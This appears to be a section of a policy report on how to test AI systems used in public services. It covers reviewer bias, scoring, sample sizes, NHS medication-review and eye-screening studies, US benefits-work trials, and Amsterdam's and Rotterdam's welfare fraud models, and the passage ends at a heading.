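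Reviewers should also answer before they see the AI's output, or they may be swayed by it. The clinician in the NHS study saw the system's output first and agreed with it on whether there was a problem in 95.7% of cases. When Normand and colleagues ran the system ten times on each patient, its answer often changed, especially for patients it had not flagged at first. From this they estimated that the system and the clinician should agree in at most 87.8% of cases. They attribute the difference of 7.9 percentage points to the clinician being swayed, and consider this a minimum estimate of the effect.

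The NHS clinician also judged 73 patients flagged by established prescribing safety rules, and disagreed with the rule in 22 cases (30.1%). With only one reviewer, there is no way to tell whether the clinician noticed something about these patients that a fixed rule misses or was too lenient.

Taking the majority answer from several reviewers can correct individual mistakes. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of cases. The gain shrinks if they tend to make the same mistakes, which is likely if they trained in the same office, and disappears if they always do.

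The tester should decide in advance how to combine the reviewers' answers and publish how often they disagreed. In Carol's case, one reviewer out of three would have refused. A majority vote turns this into a clear answer and hides that a reasonable official might have decided otherwise. It may be fairer to report results for unanimous and split cases separately.

Some tasks have no single right answer. Two questionnaires for an employer may both be good, one more thorough and the other easier to understand. Magesh and colleagues therefore showed reviewers pairs of questionnaires for the same claim, without revealing who or what had written them, and asked which would be better to send. With this method, researchers do not have to define a good questionnaire, and reviewers must weigh each one's strengths and weaknesses together.

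Blind comparison only shows which letter a reviewer prefers, though, and both letters may be bad. Sensitivity and specificity can't be calculated from these preferences. Reviewers may also favor polished prose over substance, or recognize an AI's writing by its style. The method suits drafts and summaries, but is a weak way to find out whether someone like Carol qualifies.

For most eligibility tests, the best affordable choice is probably to have two or three experts separately judge a random sample of frozen files, without seeing the original decision or the AI's output. Appeals can then serve as a check. If the experts uphold most of the decisions that tribunals overturned on the same facts, something is wrong with the experts or their instructions.

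### Choose a score that reflects the harm

Accuracy treats every error alike. Suppose that in 1,000 claims, system A wrongly refuses 10 people and makes 100 unnecessary phone calls, while system B wrongly refuses 40 people and makes 20 unnecessary calls. System B is more accurate, at 94% against 89%. But if a wrong refusal counts as five penalty points and an unnecessary call as one, A has 150 points and B has 220, so A is better. Someone has to choose these weights, and should do so before seeing the results. Normand and colleagues suggest that a score for medication reviews could likewise penalise missed problems more than false alarms.

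Case managers will also want to know how many of a system's flags are correct. As in the NHS study, that depends on how common problems are. Suppose a system with the same sensitivity (100%) and specificity (83.1%) flagged benefit claims that need more evidence, and so wrongly flagged 16.9% of the rest. The first column of figures uses the NHS sample's share of problem cases:

| Per 1,000 claims | 74.4% need more evidence | 10% need more evidence |
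|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 744 | 100 |
| False flags | 256 × 0.169 = 43 | 900 × 0.169 = 152 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 744 ÷ 787 = 94.5% | 100 ÷ 252 = 39.7% |

With the same system, case managers would go from rarely seeing a false flag to seeing more false flags than correct ones. Many would probably start to ignore the flags.

The table holds specificity constant, but it can also change with the mix of cases. When Normand and colleagues estimated performance for the wider population, specificity rose to 92.3%, probably because ordinary patients without a problem have simpler records. At that specificity, 59% of flags would be correct when 10% of cases have a problem. The estimate is uncertain because it depends on only five false flags.

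### How many cases are enough?

If a system is right in 90% of all cases, the rate measured on a sample will be somewhat above or below 90%. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of cases in the sample. With 100 cases the margin is 5.9 percentage points, so the measured rate would usually fall between 84% and 96%. With 10,000 cases it is 0.6 points, because a hundred times as many cases makes the margin ten times smaller.

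Even a sample of 10,000 cases can be too small to measure how errors affect particular groups. Respiratory disease is the main condition in 4% of PIP assessments, which would give 400 cases and a margin of error of 2.9 points. Visual disorders account for 1%, which would give 100 cases and a margin of 5.9 points. Comparing two groups requires even more cases. If a system is right for 90% of one group and 85% of another, with 100 cases in each, the margin on the difference is about 9 points, so the test could easily miss the gap. With 1,000 cases in each group, the margin is about 3 points. The NHS study had between 6 and 10 patients for each prescribing rule, far too few to show which kinds of problem the system handles worst.

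Repeated measurements don't solve this. The Colorado trial collected 788 questionnaires, but they came from 200 claims and eight adjudicators. Magesh and colleagues widened their margins of error to allow for differences between adjudicators. Running a system ten times on Carol's file shows how consistent the system is on that file, but the results still cover only one claimant.

An expert who spent 20 minutes on each file would need more than 3,300 hours, about two years of full-time work, to supply answers for 10,000 files. Using the recorded decisions as the answers would take almost no extra work, but a larger sample does not correct their errors. A tester can use both by scoring every case against the recorded decision and having experts review a few hundred chosen at random. The experts' answers show how often the recorded decisions are wrong, and whether they are wrong more often for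 some groups than for others.

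## What have tests on NHS records found?

Two NHS studies got their reference answers in different ways. Normand and colleagues had a clinician judge 277 patients' medication one by one. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues scored eight commercial systems against grades that NHS staff had already given to photographs from about 200,000 eye screening visits (*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, 2025). The medication study is small but describes each error in detail, while the eye study gives less detail about individual errors but is large enough to compare groups of patients.

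### Medication reviews in Cheshire and Merseyside

Researchers in government and at several universities wrote the medication study, and one of them also works at the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced AI models. Their data linked GP, prescription and hospital records for 2,125,549 adults, more than a quarter of whom live in the most deprived tenth of England's neighbourhoods. They tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The model received each patient's history in date order with a long set of instructions, and could not look anything up or ask questions.

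Clear-cut prescribing errors are rare. At any moment, about 0.14% of patients meet one of the eight error rules that the team analysed, so a random sample of a few hundred would probably contain none. The team therefore chose 300 people from a test set of 200,000:

- 100 who had broken at least one prescribing safety rule, for example by taking an anti-inflammatory painkiller despite a peptic ulcer
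- 100 who had broken none, but were similar in age, sex, number of prescriptions and recent GP activity
- 100 others who had broken none, half of them flagged by the system and half not.

After exclusions, 277 patients remained. The clinician marked the system's output for each patient at up to three levels, going on to the next level only if the system had passed the one before.

| Level | Patients who passed |
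|---|---|
| The system flagged a patient who had a problem | 206 of 206 |
| It identified all the problems correctly | 121 of 206 |
| It proposed the right action | 71 of 121 |

The system also correctly found no problem in 59 patients. It was therefore fully correct for 71 + 59 = 130 of the 277 patients, or 46.9% (95% confidence interval 41.1% to 52.8%). It was fully correct for only about a third of the patients who had a problem.

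Most of the other outputs were partly right. In 57 cases, the system named both real and false problems. In another 28, every problem it named was real, but it missed at least one other. It proposed a plainly wrong action for only four of the 121 patients whose problems it had correctly identified.

The 46.9% also depends on who was in the sample. Normand and colleagues estimate that 41.5% of the wider population has a medication problem, compared with 74.4% of the sample. If the system handled those problems as well as it did in the sample, and raised no problem for 92.3% of the other patients, as they estimate, about 68% of its outputs would be fully correct. But 41.5% is a surprisingly high share of adults to need a change to their medication. The clinician saw the system's output first, which may have led them to accept some problems that a doctor working alone would not have flagged.

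Flagging every problem could help a practice choose whom to review even if the advice is often wrong, but this system also flagged 46.3% of patients with no breach of the safety rules, so it would not narrow the choice much. Across the region, it would flag close to a million such patients, and the NHS already lacks the staff to meet its targets for medication reviews.

### Most failures were about context

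The authors found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them into five kinds:

| Kind of failure | Number | Example of the system's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Acting too soon on uncertain information | 51 | Stop the contraceptive pill because of a pregnancy recorded five months ago, without checking whether the patient is still pregnant |
| Applying a guideline without adjusting it to the patient | 49 | Restart four heart drugs for a frail woman of 80 |
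| Misunderstanding how care works in the UK | 30 | Urgently start insulin for a woman with type 1 diabetes, who must already be getting it from a hospital |
| Getting a fact wrong | 25 | Treat Monomil XL, a heart drug, as an opioid |
| Choosing an unsafe route to the right goal | 23 | Stop amitriptyline at once, when the dose should come down over weeks |

An 80-year-old woman had heart failure, coronary heart disease and chronic kidney disease. Nine months earlier, she had stopped taking aspirin, a statin and two other heart drugs. The system treated each missing drug as an error and recommended restarting all four. That might have been good advice for someone younger and fitter, but the clinician judged that stopping the drugs had been appropriate end-of-life planning.

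Another patient, a woman of 56, took two ramipril tablets for her blood pressure, one of 2.5 mg and one of 1.25 mg. The system flagged this as a duplicate and advised stopping the smaller tablet. Her intended dose was 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides. The model made both kinds of mistake even though its instructions said that doctors often prescribe two strengths to reach a dose and that it should consider whether a patient was near the end of life.

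The instructions may have contributed to other failures, as the paper acknowledges. They called for decisive action, and a referral to a specialist did not count unless the system specified what needed to happen. In 42 cases the system acted without gathering information it needed, and in 12 more it had the right goal but should have gathered more information first. These 54 cases make up 30% of all failures. The paper suggests letting a system request information.

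Only the 25 factual errors, 14% of the total, came from wrong medical knowledge. The paper attributes the other 86% to poor use of context, and concludes that giving models more medical reference material would not fix most of the failures. But it counts nine missed safety concerns as overconfidence, including several cases of patients taking methotrexate without the folic acid that should go with it, and a pharmacist might call missing that a gap in knowledge. Counting all nine as factual errors would raise the factual share to 19%, which still leaves context as the main problem.

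The system did better on more clearly defined problems. In 52 patients, the clinician agreed that a breach of one of the safety rules needed action. The system found that breach and proposed the right response in 40 (77%). This was also an easier test, because the system had to get only one problem right rather than everything in the record.

A clinician also rated the harm each failure would cause if staff followed the faulty advice without checking it. About 48% of the failures would cause no harm, 44% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One could cause severe harm, because the system advised immediately stopping verapamil without asking why the patient took it, and the drug was controlling her heart rate. Medication reviews mostly concern long-term treatment, so these ratings are weak evidence of how dangerous similar mistakes would be in an emergency department.

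### The same patient, ten times

The ten repeat runs on each patient produced too much output for the clinician to mark. Instead, one LLM turned the clinician's earlier feedback into reference answers, and another scored each run from 0 to 1. The gap between a patient's best and worst scores averaged 0.55, and only 14% of patients had nearly the same score across all ten runs. The LLM judge was much more consistent than the system, so most of this variation came from the system.

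On a later run, the system again flagged 96.4% of the patients it had flagged the first time, but only 62.9% of those it had not flagged stayed unflagged. At these rates, a typical rerun would miss about seven of the 206 patients with a problem. The 100% sensitivity therefore comes from one good run, and a practice using the system can't rely on it to catch everyone.

Normand and colleagues used the same automatic scoring to compare models. The main system scored 0.459, a smaller model from the same family 0.334, and Google's MedGemma, which has extra medical training, 0.239. The comparison probably favours the main system, because the reference answers came from a clinician who was reviewing its output. Another model could have lost points for identifying a real problem that both the system and the clinician had missed.

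To test for one kind of bias, the researchers added a line to each record saying that the patient was White, Asian or Black, and changed nothing else. The average scores were 0.472, 0.474 and 0.471, which is good evidence that the label alone did not make the system less accurate on average. The system could still be less accurate for real patients in some groups, because their records may also differ in the illnesses and medicines they list and in how much the GPs wrote down.

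The complexity of a patient's case mattered more. On the clinician's marking, the system scored an average of 0.83 for patients taking up to four medicines and 0.65 for those taking 15 or more. It was therefore least reliable for the patients who most need a medication review. Age, number of medicines and number of long-term conditions together explained only 10% of the variation in scores, so a practice could not make the system safe simply by not using it for complicated patients.

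### Would a newer model do better?

A newer or stronger model would probably do better, but nobody seems to have published a rerun on these records. The model used was the best of those the team tested inside the secure environment, but it is now more than a year old and was never among the strongest closed models. The 46.9% figure comes from one model with one set of instructions in late 2025.

Tests elsewhere suggest that newer models still make the same kinds of error. *RxEval* (2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on choosing prescriptions. Its review of errors found that frontier models repeatedly did not account for facts stated in the record, such as an allergy, or failed to infer facts they needed, such as poor kidney function from a patient's blood results.

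*Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the case of the woman of 80, using 467 questions to test whether a model changes its answer when a detail about the patient changes. Models did well when the detail pointed to a familiar danger, but struggled when it meant that a warning no longer applied. They often mentioned the new detail in their reasoning but still gave the old answer.

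A stronger model would still lack the clinical notes and part of the hospital record, which might show what patients wanted from treatment or why a specialist had chosen a drug. With the notes, the same model might have avoided some of the failures. But the single clinician tended to agree with the system, so the true share of fully correct outputs may be below 46.9%. It isn't clear from the study which effect is larger.

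### Eight eye screening systems on the same images

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye, and cause blindness. The NHS invites everyone with diabetes aged 12 or over to have their eyes photographed every year or two. In England, up to three trained graders examine the images, which number more than 12 million a year. Scotland has used a simpler automatic grader since 2011, but the rest of the UK relied entirely on people as of 2025, according to *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening* (Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues, 2025). The paper sets out how the UK National Screening Committee weighs evidence on AI systems for this screening.

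Rudnicka and colleagues tested AI as a first filter. If a system finds no disease, the patient returns for the next routine screening. If it finds any sign of disease or can't read the image, a human grader takes over. The test used all 202,886 visits with images to the North East London screening programme in 2021 and 2022, which covered 126,365 people and about 1.2 million images. The reference answer was the final human grade for the worse eye.

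The researchers invited 25 vendors, and eight took part. *Methodology for independent evaluation of algorithms for automated analysis of medical images* (Fajtl, Welikala and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers kept the human grades from the vendors. Each vendor received images, without grades, from 1,000 older visits by people who were not in the main test, to check that its software worked. The vendor then sent its software to the researchers, who ran it offline on a secure server at the hospital. They stored the human grades and patient details separately, and matched them to the outputs by code number only after the software had run.

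This separation was especially useful because one vendor, NEC, also makes the database that stores the screening programme's images and grades. The researchers say no vendor had used the programme's images to develop its system.

Fajtl and colleagues needed about 200,000 visits because proliferative retinopathy, the most dangerous form of the disease, appears in only 0.5–1% of visits. In this form, new blood vessels grow in the eye and can lead to loss of sight. With 100,000 visits, the researchers expected only 100 to 150 cases among Black patients. If a system found 96% of 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from 90.0% to 98.9%. With 300 cases, it would run from 93.1% to 97.9%. They wanted the lower ends of these intervals to differ by no more than about one percentage point between ethnic groups, and doubling the number of visits achieved this. The final data had 397 cases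 among Black patients and about 700 each among White and South Asian patients.

The systems differed enormously. In this table, "referable" disease means disease that needs more than routine screening:

| System | Referable disease found | Proliferative disease found | False positives among people with no visible disease | Visits left for human graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.5% | 61.4% | 73.5% |
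| EyeArt | 98.2% | 99.4% | 26.4% | 48.5% |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 97.5% | 50.6% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 95.8% | 13.2% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 98.7% | 38.9% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 96.8% | 4.3% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 97.7% | 18.2% | 32.7% |

The systems differ partly in how readily each is set to flag disease. In 1,000 visits, about 122 patients have referable disease. NEC would miss about two of them and leave 735 visits for people to grade, while MONA would miss about 19 and leave 228. All but about one of MONA's misses would be in the mildest referable category, early retinopathy with signs of damage near the centre of the retina. But some systems are better than others. EyeArt found almost as much disease as NEC with less than half the false positives, and MONA found more disease than Retmarker with fewer false positives.

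The screening programme expects its human graders to find more than 85% of referable disease and to clear more than 80% of people without it. Only Remidio would meet both standards. The paper gives less weight to the second, because people check everything that these systems flag. A flagged patient takes some staff time but does not automatically go to hospital.

Few of the missed cases were urgent. Among 18,887 visits by people with referable disease and good eyesight, each system missed between 5 and 24 that led to an urgent hospital referral for diabetic eye disease.

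Some of the false positives may also be real disease. A second person checks only 10% of the images that the first grader considers clear, so when the system spots disease that the first grader missed, the result is usually counted as a false positive. The paper calls the final grade a pragmatic standard for this reason. Rechecking a few hundred disputed images would have shown how often the first grader had missed disease that the system found.

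### Equal at finding severe disease, unequal in false alarms

Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that the systems showed "equitable performance across population subgroups". The results support this for severe disease, where each system's sensitivity typically varied by less than 2 percentage points between groups defined by age, sex, ethnicity or deprivation, and by up to 7 points for the oldest patients. Human graders also do worse with older people, whose cataracts and small pupils make the photographs harder to read. At the first reading, graders recognised 99.4% of active proliferative disease in people under 30 as needing referral, compared with 91.7% in people aged 75 or over.

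By contrast, the false positive rate among people with no visible disease varied by as much as 44 percentage points between groups within a single system. The paper's main table covers a slightly wider population, everyone without referable disease. In that population, DRISTi flagged 25.4% of people aged 30 to 44 and 66.4% of those aged 75 or over.

The NHS's choice of product would affect whether White or Black patients had more false alarms. DRISTi wrongly flagged 54.4% of White patients and 37.8% of Black patients, while EyeArt wrongly flagged 35.8% and 48.1%. White patients in this programme are older on average, which may explain part of DRISTi's gap but not EyeArt's.

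The conclusion is also weaker for referable disease as a whole, the study's main measure. Six of the eight systems detected a smaller share of it in Black patients than in White patients, with no overlap between the confidence intervals for any of the six. The gap was largest for Retmarker (80.3% against 87.6%) and DRISTi (83.9% against 91.0%). The mildest referable category, which the systems miss most often, makes up about 78% of Black patients' referable cases and 70% of White patients'. That difference would account for only about 1 of the 7 percentage points in DRISTi's gap. Human graders also disagree most about mild disease, so errors in the reference answers may explain some of the rest.

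How much the false alarms matter depends on how the NHS uses the system's flags. If graders don't know that a system has flagged an image, they will probably judge it as they do now, and the patient may never notice. Macdonald and colleagues warn that graders who do know may be swayed towards finding disease. More patients would then make unnecessary and worrying trips to hospital, and with a system like DRISTi most of those patients would be old. The same false alarm rates would be much harder to defend if the NHS later let a system refer patients without a human check.

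### When the vendor runs the test

Vendors also publish large tests on NHS images. The ARIES study, *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (Oberije, Currie and colleagues, 2025), tested DeepHealth's system on 306,839 screening cases from three parts of England. Its authors include staff of DeepHealth and Kheiron Medical Technologies. Two people normally read each mammogram. The study calculated what would have happened if the AI had replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first.

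Reading work would have fallen by 39.6% or 42.5%, depending on the set-up. Cancers found would have gone from 8.1 to 8.0 per 1,000 cases, and fewer women would have been called back for more tests. The results passed the study's safety tests in every age, breast density and ethnic group. The safety tests could rule out only a relative loss of more than 5% of cancers found, or about 4 per 10,000 cases.

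This study was careful in several ways. NHS staff were among its authors, the AI system had not been trained on images from these centres, and the team fixed the system's settings before the analysis. The study also counted 379 cancers that appeared between screenings, which a test limited to cancers found at screening would have left out. The AI had flagged about 41% of them.

However, it handled ethnicity much more coarsely than the eye study did. Only one centre supplied the data, and the main comparison put 33,505 cases from Asian women, 19,273 from Black women and 12,282 from women of mixed or other ethnicity into one "non-White" group. If the AI had done worse for Black women and better for Asian women, the combined result could have hidden the difference. The team also ran the system at several settings but presented one for each set-up.

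Fajtl and colleagues write that vendor-led studies typically give more optimistic results than independent tests of the same eye screening systems. This does not mean that ARIES is wrong, and its results can't be compared directly with those of a study on a different disease. The independent eye study provides a comparison that no single vendor has much reason to publish. It tested eight rival products on the same patients and named the ones that did badly. The researchers had no commercial interest in any of the products, and they chose the groups and the measures. A hospital deciding between EyeArt and EyeCheckup can see that EyeArt found more disease with about half the false positives.

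The test was independent, but vendors could still refuse to take part. One reason they gave for withdrawing was that they were not confident their system would do well on these images. The eight that stayed may therefore be better than the market average. The NHS could learn about the other 17 by buying only systems that have been through the same test.

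## What have tests on benefits records found?

Two American studies of benefits work tested whether staff do better work with an AI system than without one, which the medication and eye studies did not. In Colorado, Magesh and colleagues had unemployment adjudicators draft follow-up questions on past claims, with and without an LLM. In Los Angeles, another team measured how a chatbot's right and wrong suggestions changed caseworkers' answers about food assistance. The European evidence comes mainly from audits of simpler models that score claimants for the risk of fraud or error.

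### Drafting questions for unemployment claims

When a Colorado adjudicator can't tell from the forms why someone left a job, she sends questions to the claimant, the employer or both, and the exchange can take weeks. Magesh and colleagues built a tool that uses two LLMs to help write these questions. The first reads the claim and suggests topics to ask about, such as an accusation that the worker fell asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator picks from these topics or types her own instructions. The second LLM then drafts questions, which she can edit, delete or add to.

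The state required all the data to stay in its own secure cloud environment, so the team could use only open-weight models. They chose the small Llama 3 8B and trained it further on the agency's records, using 46,000 examples for the question drafter. These came from adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced, and a larger model corrected the grammar of the examples and made them more specific. The records didn't include the instructions an adjudicator would type into the tool, so other LLMs wrote some to fit each set of questions.

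Eight adjudicators then worked through 200 past claims at ten a week, alternating between a week with the tool and a week without it. Each claim went to four of them, two with the tool and two without. They produced 788 drafts. Six quality reviewers and senior managers made 1,598 blind comparisons between these drafts, the questions staff had originally sent, and drafts by the tool alone. The main results were:

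| Comparison | Number | Which the reviewers preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with the tool or without it | 750 | No clear difference |
| Tool alone or original questions | 90 | Tool 54%, original 31%, equal 14% |
| Adjudicator without the tool or original questions | 105 | Adjudicator 56%, original 26% |
| Adjudicator with the tool or tool alone | 202 | Adjudicator with the tool, by a clear margin |

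The tool didn't save time either. Adjudicators finished a draft four seconds faster with it on average, a difference that could easily be chance. They reported that it helped them deal with simple claims, but on complex ones editing took up the time they had saved. Their questionnaires also grew slightly, from 3.8 questions to 4.3.

The adjudicators sent only 22% of the tool's drafts unchanged, and the reviewers thought the adjudicators' edits improved them. All eight adjudicators called the tool useful and said they would use it at least sometimes, although only half thought it saved them time. An agency that relied on a staff survey would probably have bought the tool.

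### Why past work was a misleading comparison

Reviewers preferred the tool's questions to the original ones by 23 percentage points, but they preferred the unaided adjudicators' questions to the originals by 30 points. Much of the apparent benefit of AI may therefore have come from taking part in a trial. An agency that compared the tool only with its old files would probably have bought it too.

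Magesh and colleagues give three possible explanations. The agency chose the eight adjudicators, who may have been more skilled than the people who wrote the original questions. The adjudicators also worked without a backlog and saw each claim laid out on one screen. Finally, people often take more care when they know someone is studying them (the Hawthorne effect).

The trial can't separate these explanations. The team could have controlled for skill by comparing the adjudicators' trial drafts with questions the same adjudicators had sent in their ordinary work, but it had left their old claims out of the sample.

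The evidence that the tool "significantly outperformed" the original questions is also weaker than the paper's wording suggests. A gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if the reviewers had no preference. The paper also concludes that the tool performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions, but its reviewers preferred the unaided adjudicators to the tool alone. A fairer conclusion is that the tool probably writes better questions than overworked staff did, but worse ones than careful staff can.

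According to the paper, that could still be valuable in a recession, when claims surge and agencies hire inexperienced people. The paper also reports a hint that the tool makes adjudicators more consistent. Two adjudicators said it often helped them find new topics. Without the tool, these two wrote worse questions than their colleagues, and with it the gap disappeared.

This finding is based on only two people. The team also grouped the adjudicators by what they reported about the tool, and those it happened to help were the most likely to praise it. The paper describes this as a benefit for less experienced staff, but the comparison did not group adjudicators by experience. A proper test would recruit new adjudicators and set the groups in advance.

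The trial used old claims, so no claimant or employer received the questions. It couldn't measure whether better questions lead to fewer rounds of letters, more accurate decisions or fewer appeals. It also used a small model from 2024, so its results are weak evidence of what a current model could do in the same environment.

### How wrong suggestions affect food assistance advice

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when an AI system gives staff a wrong answer. Its participants were 125 caseworkers from non-profits in Los Angeles, who help people apply for SNAP and many other programmes but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules. A control group of 31 worked unaided, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question.

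The researchers had collected correct and incorrect suggestions from LLMs beforehand and chose which to show, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%. The results therefore depend less on which model was current at the time.

Unaided caseworkers got 49% of questions right. Chatbot suggestions that were 53–73% accurate added 8 percentage points, those 80–93% accurate added 24, and those 96–100% accurate added 27, only slightly more. Even when every suggestion was correct, caseworkers got only 65% of the hard questions right, because they often rejected the advice. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau".

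The averages hide a good deal of damage. For 35 questions, the team had both a right and a wrong suggestion, and could compare how caseworkers did with each:

| Questions | Wrong suggestion | No suggestion | Right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 29.7% | 75.0% | 85.4% |
| Medium (11) | 22.2% | 53.9% | 79.1% |
| Hard (20) | 13.2% | 22.4% | 67.7% |
| All (35) | 18.5% | 38.0% | 72.9% |

On easy questions, a wrong suggestion lowered caseworkers' scores by 45 points and a right one raised them by only 10, so a chatbot would have to be right about 81% of the time on them to leave caseworkers no worse off. On hard questions, 17% would be enough. These thresholds are rough, especially the one for easy questions, because there were only four. They also assume that people trust a good chatbot as much as a bad one. That seems to be true here, since caseworkers' opinions of the chatbot's accuracy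 had almost no relation to its real accuracy.

The chatbot that inspired the study, made by the company Nava, answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and 76% of the open-ended versions. It would probably help caseworkers with unfamiliar rules, but could do harm where they already know the answer. A service could reduce this risk by limiting the chatbot to difficult topics. A test would then have to report results by difficulty, because one overall score would not show which topics to include.

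The 49% is not an estimate of how often real clients get bad advice. The researchers chose difficult questions and asked caseworkers not to use Google or other tools they would normally have. They also picked the most plausible wrong suggestions they could find, which may have made the chatbot's mistakes harder to spot than usual. In addition, 37% of participants failed an attention-check question.

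### Using error records without releasing the files

The questions were difficult because the researchers based the topics on mistakes that agencies had made. In the US, quality control reviewers re-examine SNAP cases and record what went wrong, such as income the household didn't report or an expense the agency wrongly deducted. The Department of Agriculture collects these findings in a database.

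Gosciak and colleagues used the recorded errors, along with advice from former state auditors, to choose scenarios. GPT-4 then wrote questions about invented clients, so no caseworker or model needed to see a real claimant's file. The auditors revised the questions, and at least two confirmed each answer. In one question, a client wants to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The deduction is valid for a client of 60 or over, but not for a younger adult without a disability.

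This makes invented cases more useful with little effort, because it directs the test towards rules that officials are known to get wrong. A tester could also use the error data to give common mistakes more weight in the results than rare ones. For PIP, the published reasons why tribunals overturn decisions would be a start, but categories as broad as "different conclusion on substantially the same facts" are too vague to write questions from. DWP would need to release reasons for each activity it assesses, such as cooking or dressing.

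Questions written this way still have the other limits of invented cases. Error records also omit any mistake the reviewers missed, and they describe errors by agency staff, whose work differs from that of the people in this experiment. The caseworkers reported that only about half the questions resembled their daily work.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Fraud and error scores affect claimants differently, because a false alarm brings suspicion on someone who has done nothing wrong. When a person applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements or turn up at the applicant's home.

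The city designed a model called Smart Check to take over this first screening. It scored each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and past benefits, and deliberately left out gender, nationality and age. The city had trained it on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a story first published by *MIT Technology Review*.

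Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom that worked on the story, requested the model in January 2023 under public records law. The city handed over the model and its code, but data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. So the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and returned only totals. These were the numbers of people the model had rightly flagged, wrongly flagged, rightly left alone and missed, broken down by gender, age, citizenship and parenthood.

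Whether the original model looks biased against foreigners depends on how one uses these totals:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

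Measures can conflict like this whenever the share of people who need investigating differs between groups. Suppose 60 in 100 people need investigating in one group, and 40 in 100 in another. In both groups, a model finds half of these people, and two-thirds of the people it flags do need investigating. It wrongly flags 15 of the 40 people who don't need investigating in the first group, or 38%, and 10 of the 60 in the second, or 17%. A model that makes mistakes generally can't close all the gaps between groups, but a more accurate model could narrow several at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in concluding that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

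The figures in the table imply that staff judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch. Part of this difference may come from bias in the labels, which the city admitted were open to interpretation.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who are wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Testers need outcomes only for the people the model flagged, so they can use this measure even when nobody has investigated the rest.

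The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Unusually, the city also measured its caseworkers' errors and found that they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

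To correct the model, the city retrained it, giving less weight to past cases where a non-Western applicant had deserved investigation and more weight to those where a non-Western applicant had not. On the test data, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

A live pilot followed in mid-2023, with nearly 1,600 applications. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often, and women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. It also led to more investigations than caseworkers had, and was hardly better than they were at finding applications that deserved one.

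The model probably flagged too many people because its training data came only from people whom staff had already investigated, a form of selective labels. More than half of those people had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A higher threshold would probably have fixed the excess of flags, but not the new bias.

The reversal for women may have been partly due to chance. If the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the gap of 2.2 points would be smaller than its margin of error of about 3 points. If both rates were twice as high, the gap would be slightly larger than its margin of error. Amsterdam's project manager wanted another 12 months of testing, which could have shown whether the reversal was due to chance.

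Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The Lighthouse Reports analysis also found that parents were more likely to be wrongly flagged. The city replied that its own analysis hadn't looked at whether applicants had children.

The Dutch government's Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, marks it as out of use. But the entry still includes the claims that the model treats most groups more equally than the existing process and assesses applications better than staff. These were hopes for the pilot, and the entry does not include its results.

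After stopping, Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, whose own bias it had measured. The city promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that other audits could copy its arrangement with the city, in which outsiders write the tests and the agency runs them. This arrangement requires some trust in the agency, because the journalists could not check the records behind the totals. The city also failed to reproduce some of its earlier results exactly. An independent auditor with access to the records could check the totals, and keeping a fixed copy of the test data would help make the results reproducible.

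### Rotterdam released more but had tested less

Rotterdam gave welfare recipients risk scores from 2017 to 2021 and investigated those who scored highest, according to the web page *rotterdam risk score*. The inputs included people's mental health history, relationships and languages. Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* spent two years using freedom of information law to get the code, the model and the training data. With all three, they could run experiments themselves instead of relying on the city for totals.

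They found that the model was biased against groups including women, parents and non-native Dutch speakers. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) reported that experts judged it only marginally better than picking people at random. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. The city had the records needed for this check throughout the four years it used the scores.

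According to the Pulitzer Center story, the 2023 investigation forced Rotterdam to suspend the system, but the scoring had already ended in 2021.

### Britain's model for Universal Credit advances

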